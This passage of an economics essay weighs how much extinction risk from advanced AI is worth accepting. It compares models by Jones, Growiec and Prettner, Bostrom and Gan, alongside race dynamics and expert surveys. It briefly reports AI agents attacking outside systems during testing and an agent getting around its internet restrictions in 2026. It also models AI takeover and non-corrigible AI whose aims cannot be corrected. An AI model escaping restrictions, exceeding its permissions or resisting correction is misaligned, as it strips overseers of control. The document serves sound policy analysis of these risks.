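If AI doesn't reduce mortality, a society that puts more weight on the future accepts less extinction risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the singularity cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. A patient society cares more about the distant future, when ordinary growth would have brought people close to the ceiling, so it gains less from faster growth and loses more from extinction. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, which in practice is close to giving survival absolute priority.

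If AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff to about 91%, partly because of population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with very little discounting the additional people dominate the total. He uses a second example to show that longer lives can justify a very large risk even without permanent population growth. In it, the same number of people are born each year, each lives twice as long, and there is no discounting. The cutoff is then 50%, more than 40 points lower. This result depends on treating a population twice as large as twice as good, which many people would reject.

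Governments use discount rates in between. Houlden reports that in early 2024 the White House endorsed 2% and the UK government 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project. Extinction risk can itself act as a discount rate, since a 1% annual chance of extinction from other causes reduces the expected value of next year's wellbeing by 1%. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies extinction risk as a source of impatience and concludes that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.

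### Rich and poor

Jones expects rich people to be less willing to gamble than poorer people, because a year of life is worth more to the rich relative to consumption. In the worked case with γ = 2, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the AI should run until consumption reaches about $63,000 a year. Someone who starts at $20,000 would want to run it for more than 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%, while someone who already consumes more than $63,000 would never want to run it. Even at a 2% annual risk, people who consume less than about $34,000 would still want to run it for some time.

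A safety rule that suits rich countries could therefore be too strict for poor ones. But this calculation assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poorer people would bear the same risk for a much smaller benefit. At γ = 2, the formula also absurdly implies that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year has negative wellbeing and would be better off dead, so it can't show how much risk the world's poorest people would accept.

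### A much stricter limit

The people who decide how much risk to accept may have unusual attitudes to risk as well as unusual incomes. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide for everyone. They see signs of exceptionally little aversion to existential risk in these people's careers and public statements. Growiec and Prettner instead ask how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate.

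They break the danger into four steps. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions from people with probability p₂. Its aims then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is a probability p₄ that the AI is non-corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its aims when they later turn out to be harmful. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

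$$p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

If each step has a probability of 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

In their account, a takeover is also necessary for explosive growth, because slow human decision-makers would hold everything else up. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover. With one, they consider rates from 5 to 40%, and their main case uses 30%, the upper end of the historical growth rate of computing power. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the results table and summary both give 0.28%.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. If a non-corrigible AI would cause extinction after 50 years, the planner would accept AI only if the probability of non-corrigibility were below about 1.2%. If the danger kept rising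 with consumption, the planner would never accept AI.

These limits depend heavily on γ, as Jones's do. At γ = 1, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45%, or certain extinction after 42 years. At γ = 2, the highest acceptable immediate risk is about 1 in 87,000. Growiec and Prettner say that more patient people would tolerate a higher immediate risk, but in their results this is true only when γ is 1 or less. At γ = 1.5, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% reduces the highest acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to 0.22%.

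Jones's cutoff at γ = 2 is thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, and most of the difference comes from the value of a year of life. Jones chooses ū so that this value matches what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence and give subsistence a wellbeing of zero. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, apparently because they measure annual consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5, or $20 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. At γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption.

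Nobody could justify values like these from what people pay for safety. With Jones's value of 6 years of consumption and nothing else changed, the 0.28% limit rises to about 16%. If subsistence were $500 a year, the limit would be about 6%. Growiec and Prettner say their results are robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but they vary risk aversion, growth and discounting while keeping the starting level of consumption fixed.

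Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at γ = 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the payments begin with the takeover, and consumption that grows at 30% a year recovers from an 87.5% cut in about seven years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a country should spend today, when its economy is growing at 2%. They conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low. They may well be right, but the ordinary value of a statistical life supports that conclusion better than this calculation does.

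Their model doesn't include the longer lives in Jones's model. They discuss the possibility that AI reduces extinction risk from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and treat this as equivalent to his mortality case. They reply that those other risks are tiny compared with the risk from AI. But they don't address Jones's main gain, which comes from preventing ordinary deaths. In his model, 1% of people die of ordinary causes every year.

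### Growth without AI

Jones's first model leaves out ordinary growth, so switching the AI off means consumption never rises again. Houlden lets the economy grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. In a case very close to log utility, with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, this shortens the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In another case, it becomes best not to use AI at all.

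In the worked case at γ = 2, with ordinary growth of 2% and a discount rate of 2%, the best running time also falls, from 4.5 years to zero. This is because the AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to improve without the AI. Jones's 4% therefore overstates the risk worth running for 10% growth. Houlden finds that the change has only a modest effect at 30% growth.

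He then adds the option to wait. In his first test, a six-month pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI then delivers 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only when γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. At most, it raises the discounted value of the future by about 3%. In the other cases, the postponed growth is worth more than the added safety.

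In his second test, the planner chooses how long to pause, and the annual risk falls by 10 or 20% for each year of waiting. Houlden originally found that no pause was worthwhile unless the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. He issued a correction in August 2025 because his code had settled on the best choice among nearby options and missed better ones further away. With the code fixed, pauses are worthwhile in more cases. For example, at γ = 2, with a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, a ten-year pause produces more expected welfare than using the AI immediately. A very short pause can look pointless even when a long one is worthwhile, because the risk has to fall a long way before the planner would run the AI for much longer.

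### Evidence for the assumptions

Economists estimate γ from ordinary decisions, such as how much people work or save. Growiec and Prettner cite several such studies and say most of the estimates are above 1, which favors the lower cutoffs. But these decisions involve moderate changes in income, so they provide little evidence about a 55-fold increase. The standard formula also uses γ to measure both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that neither attitude necessarily predicts how people feel about extinction.

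The value of a year of life has better support because it is based on the value of a statistical life. For Americans, a value of 4 to 6 years of consumption is reasonable, but 430 is not.

The assumed growth rates have the least support. The US economy has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones describes his 10% as giving AI the benefit of the doubt. Growiec and Prettner base their 30% on the growth of computing power, on the theory that a fully automated economy could grow as fast as its hardware. At γ = 2 this uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because even infinite consumption raises Jones's cutoff only to 7.1%.

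Mortality matters much more than economic growth. Jones mentions protein folding and drug discovery, where AI already helps researchers, but faster research is a long way from halving the death rate. A regulator who thinks γ is about 2 should spend less time on growth forecasts and more on whether AI would extend lives, by how much, and whether a safer AI could do the same a few years later.

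## When is it worth delaying AI to make it safer?

Jones mostly models a choice between taking a gamble and refusing it, but a government could also take it later, when safety work has improved the odds. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a long wait would usually be a mistake. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI, one that far surpasses human abilities, might be able to save most of them. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it accumulates during the wait, and a successful operation would add many years of life.

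His simplest model compares launching such an AI immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the AI could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live roughly another 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40, \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 97\%$$

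If the AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 97% cutoff depends on giving full weight to years that are centuries away. With a 3% discount rate and Bostrom's constant death rates, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the cutoff falls to 44%. The 33% cutoff falls to 15%. Like Jones's cutoffs, these apply only to the choice between AI now and no AI ever.

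### How long to wait

Bostrom next supposes that safety work lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the risk if the AI launches today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The annual death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the AI should launch immediately. The table applies the formula to a range of values.

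| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are most worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety work reduces it fairly slowly. Very productive safety work soon removes most of the risk, so there is less reason to keep waiting, and if the work achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay for only a small reduction in risk.

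However, Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but has far too many people dying early. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. When the risk is low, a year's delay has to lower it by about 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile at the 2.5% rate, but by only 0.7 points at the real rate. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is roughly a decade at the real rate, instead of eight months.

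The delay rule lowers the risk by 0.1 points. Under this stricter standard, which counts the lives lost by delaying AI, that reduction justifies holding systems back for about seven weeks. This assumes AI would end aging, a far stronger claim than that it would improve medicine. If AI added 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the eight-month wait would become nearly 11 years, even with Bostrom's 2.5% death rate.

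Bostrom also thinks a late pause improves safety more than an early one. Before an advanced system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their own work, so he expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then diminishing returns. He therefore recommends developing the system quickly and pausing before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. In another model, a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each safety test. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the decision about when to launch, provided developers are willing to act on the results by launching early after repeated passes and waiting after failures.

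The delay rule is a late pause because it holds back systems that developers have already built. It therefore protects people only from dangers that arise after release. But AI systems can also be dangerous before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during testing in 2026.

### Whose interests count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

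Bostrom defends the paper on the grounds that it takes only a person-affecting view. It explicitly leaves out future generations and states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards this as a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He has a point, because the paper still draws a practical conclusion. But it is legitimate to work out what one ethical view implies, and governments generally put their living citizens first.

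If future generations count fully, a very long delay could be best if it makes extinction less likely, as Bostrom argued in 2003. A civilization that might last 10 million years loses only a millionth of its future by waiting ten years, so reducing extinction risk by one in a million would justify the wait.

Living people can also care about what happens after they die. If someone values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive without AI, the 97% cutoff falls only to 94%, but the 33% cutoff falls to 20%. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, though only for those already alive. He suggests that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people want to save their parents and grandparents.

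Even for people who consider only their own interests, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on their age and health. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% annual chance of dying gains slightly from a year's delay that lowers the AI risk by 0.1 percentage points, whereas someone with a terminal illness may lose their only chance of a cure. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would usually favor an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and are less able to wait.

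### Learning before an irreversible step

A delay can also reveal whether a technology is dangerous. This information is most valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 400 units of harm. Releasing it now is worth 90 − 40 = 50 units on average, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But if waiting a year would reveal whether the system is harmful and reduce the benefit by only 5%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 units. Economists call the extra 35.5 units option value, because they come from keeping open the option not to release the system.

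This result depends on irreversibility. If officials could withdraw a dangerous system after only 20 units of harm, releasing it immediately would be worth 88, and waiting would be slightly worse.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this problem in a multi-sector economy where society learns about the risks of misuse over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and typically speed up over time. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Unregulated firms adopt the technology inefficiently when they don't bear all of the damage. Applying one rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its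 use in particular sectors.

The argument for waiting is much weaker if people learn about the technology mainly by using it. Gans (2024) also asks how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) place his work among models of learning by doing in *Technology Speed Limits*. In the example, a year of waiting that taught nobody anything would lower the value from 50 to 45.5. Using the system at a tenth of full scale for a year, and expanding only if it proved safe, would raise the value to about 82.

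Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society does if the technology succeeds or suffer less if it fails. They recommend an adaptive speed limit. This caps how far the firm may scale up by each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself.

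They prove that no other policy in their model, including a tax, has a better worst-case outcome for society than the speed limit, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can't improve on its own best path. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower than the limit, its caution never makes society worse off. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof doesn't establish how fast the limit should be, which still depends on the regulator's beliefs about the danger.

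None of these models is well suited to extinction risk. Regulators can learn from a limited release when the harm grows with the scale of use, as it does with fraud or faulty medical advice. But if even a small deployment could cause extinction, no one would survive to learn from the failure, so regulators would have to rely on tests and on evidence from less capable systems.

### When faster progress is safer

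Waiting is also dangerous, because nuclear weapons and laboratories that can modify pathogens already exist. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology in general can raise the annual risk and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Suppose existing technologies carry a 0.1% annual risk until better defenses arrive, which will take 100 years at the current pace. The total risk is a little under 10%, and doubling the pace cuts it to about 5%. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to sacrifice more for safety. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

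A contributor to a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, doubted the argument about wealth, arguing that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered and may do so no matter how rich they are.

The result also concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every technology equally. A rule that slows only the most capable AI systems lets vaccines and pathogen monitoring advance at nearly their usual pace, though without whatever help AI would have given them. McAleese (2022) considers this narrower case in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* and concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined.

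The probabilities that Shulman and Thornley use for engineered pandemics and nuclear war come to about 0.08% a year. If a superintelligent AI would eliminate both dangers, a year's delay lowers total risk only if it cuts the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. That is about a ninth of the reduction needed to make up for a year of ordinary deaths. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should therefore accept delays that someone who cares mainly about living people would refuse.

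### A risk ceiling and a deadline

All of these calculations depend on how much a month of research improves safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (not Joshua Gans, of the learning model), treats this as the central unknown. Gan considers a regulator who promises to cap the chance of catastrophe in any month. The regulator also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a foreign rival take the lead. The regulator has to make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research will be.

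In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable systems and safety research. The monthly danger is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

F is the capability of the best system, and Ḟ is the speed at which it improves. The first term, h(F), is the danger of running a system that capable, which accumulates for as long as the system runs. The second is the danger of advancing to a stronger and less familiar system. Slower progress spreads this second danger over more months without reducing it, and prolongs the first. Delay therefore lowers the total danger mainly by giving researchers time to build up safety knowledge, S. Raising S by about 0.7 halves the danger.

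Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. The ceiling is about 0.049 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's danger would be 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. At the fitted productivity, researchers could add at most 0.236 a month even if they used all the computing power, so reaching the target takes at least

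$$\frac{4.05}{0.236} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

In Gan's solution, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original path of development. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can advance at its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

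That 13% loss is more disruptive than it seems, because customers get no service at all for 30 months. It looks small only because so much of the five-year value comes in the later years. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a milder plan with 7.5 months of initial learning would also leave a risk of 8%, and would reduce five-year value by 4.1%.

Gan calls the inputs judgments, not estimates. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's opinions and also uses them to set the productivity of safety research, so that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40%. The 8% therefore follows from those opinions and is not a forecast. The policy also works much less well if lessons from early systems don't apply to later ones. If half of the knowledge were lost as AI advanced, research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for the policy to keep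 both promises.

If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing AI development make catastrophe more likely. One proposal sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. In Gan's version, this delays the final system by a year and, when the research is useless, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring AI research to use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because very dangerous systems then run for longer. A monthly ceiling on the danger also guarantees little by itself, since the total risk would be 77% if the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months.

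The same policy cuts smaller risks by about the same proportion, so the model is useful even to readers who reject the 75% figure. A full-speed risk of 5% would fall to about 0.3%. Even if a successful AI would end aging, so that a year's delay would raise people's chance of dying from ordinary causes by 0.7 percentage points, Gan's plan would be worthwhile for any initial risk above roughly 0.8%. But this holds only if safety research is nearly as productive as the scenario assumes.

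### If competitors continue

Gan's model uses a deadline to represent a rival but leaves out the rival's behavior. The AI Futures Project thinks that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest competitor, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A longer delay could let a less careful developer finish first. Suppose the leader's system carries a 5% risk today and 4% after a year's delay, while the rival's would carry 10%. The delay lowers the world's risk only if the rival has less than a one in six chance of finishing first.

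David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe does not restrain such a race. In a simplified version of his argument, two rivals compete for a prize of 100 that goes to whichever deploys first, and deployment carries a 10% chance of a disaster that means a loss of 2,000 for each of them. The first to deploy has a 90% chance of enjoying the prize, so its expected payoff is 90 − 200 = −110. The other suffers the same disaster without any chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −200. Each would therefore rather deploy than let the other do so. The gap of 90 stays the same however large the disaster is, because both rivals suffer it no matter which one deploys.

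If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −110. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. In the example, a rival that believes the other will hold back has no reason to deploy, and a worse disaster would strengthen its reason to hold back too. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies to a race in which each side already expects the other to continue. Which model fits depends mainly on whether rivals can verify each other's restraint. If neither can check the other's promise to hold back, each will still expect the other to continue, as in Tan's model.

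Tan proposes two remedies. If the winner shared enough of the prize, companies would gain little from being first. Liability for unsafe deployment could also work if the penalty were at least twice the cost of the disaster to one player. The first remedy is more convincing because no company could pay a penalty that large, although Tan maintains that the threat would still deter unsafe deployment.

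The effects of a pause also depend on how it comes about. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it may push work abroad or into military programs. An international ban could prevent this if inspectors verified compliance, but it could become permanent. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. Pausing too early may also make people less willing to accept a later pause, when it would help more.

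### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. According to The Indian Express, he wants alignment, monitoring and security work to catch up, but does not want development to stop. Gan reports that Amodei thinks slowing down could give this work an extra year or two. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, saying that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks pacing is far too weak and wants an immediate, indefinite international moratorium.

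By then some companies had slowed down on their own. After security incidents in the summer, OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It also tightened the controls around its research, and restarted the run on August 28. Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

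These pauses gave both companies time to improve containment, but the later incident suggests that OpenAI's first pause didn't solve the problem. Nobody knows how much the pauses reduced the risk of catastrophe, since, as Gan points out, no one has measured how much safety research reduces it. The pauses are some evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because both companies paused while competitors continued. But a few weeks is a small loss even for a company that leads by only a few months, and it doesn't show what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

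## Can policy rest on such uncertain probabilities?

Nobody has measured the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The published figures are opinions given in surveys and interviews, and they range from well under 1% to about 50%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from asking different people about different disasters over different periods.

### Who gives which number

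AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, and it analyzed 1,580 of the responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

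The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, and worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several checks for this. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. Those who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from people who were already worried. A more serious problem is that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at these venues.

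A self-selected group can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when nearly the same question was put to the audience of a public event at Harvard. Agreement between sources can also mislead. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) got a median of 10% from 241 language models, but thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes the expert polls.

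The AI Impacts question covers more than extinction, and its general version has no deadline. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 10% is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Extinction is harder to bring about than the collapse of civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so some might survive a collapse. The delay rule's figure of $10,000 a person is based on a catastrophe that kills everyone. Permanent disempowerment could be terrible for the survivors, but the value of a statistical life doesn't measure that harm.

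Estimates of extinction risk easily lose their deadlines when they are repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. The organizers of the interviews acknowledge that their sample isn't representative.

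The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, got much lower figures in a 2022 tournament. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of argument between the two groups did little to close the gap.

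The institute's newer panel deals mainly with the pace and effects of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81%, and another quarter at 30%. If experts disagree this much about mathematics, where everyone can eventually check the answer, it would be surprising if they agreed about extinction.

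### A lower bar for catastrophe

Other experts have estimated the chance of smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% if governments and companies did nothing new.

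| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

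The thresholds in the Delphi study are also far apart. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, which is a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The delay rule would cost a little under $300 billion, nearly three times as much as a disaster that only just met the financial threshold.

The experts thought that practical, cost-effective precautions would lower the 21.5% to about 12%. A fall of roughly 10 percentage points is worth $10 billion if the disaster causes a $100 billion loss, and $1 trillion if it kills a million people. A regulator would need to know which of these the experts had in mind and what precautions they imagined. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the precautions brief, and acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies. They also warn against combining the 18 figures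 into one probability of catastrophe, since the disasters are probably correlated.

Forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters that kill at least 800 million people produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35% for 2030. The Delphi results provide very little evidence about the chance of extinction, but they may still justify rules against cyberattacks or weapons development, because a disaster that kills a million people is worth preventing whether or not it threatens humanity.

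### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of extinction risk at all. An insurer can predict car crashes from the records of millions of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction by AI, they argue, has no reference class. People suggest analogies, such as the extinction of other species, but these cases differ from AI in too many ways to be used to estimate a probability.

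Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact without having seen one, because they can count asteroids and calculate their orbits using well-tested physics. We have no comparable theory of how an AI system would come to destroy humanity, so estimates of that risk rely on expert judgment. Such judgment deserves trust if the experts have been right before, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and people who have predicted elections or wars well may not be as good at predicting extinction.

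Ordinary scoring is also bad at detecting errors in small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster repeatedly gives a 1% chance to events that happen once in 10,000 times. The usual score squares the error, so this hundredfold exaggeration adds only about 0.0001 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still be badly wrong about rare disasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that governments owe citizens a justification for costly restrictions, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

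The evidence on forecasting largely supports doubts about these probabilities. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, but that doesn't show that they underestimated the danger, since a system can be very good at mathematics and still be safe.

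Survey answers also depend on wording. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. In the 2023 survey, run by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, 38 to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes that survey's framing and reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination.

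Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. A reduction that large would turn 5% into far less than 1 in a million, which is below the delay rule's break-even point. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that people who meant a tiny number would more naturally have written 0% or 1% than 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that researchers do believe the 5% figure, but they don't show that it is accurate.

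### What a regulator needs to know

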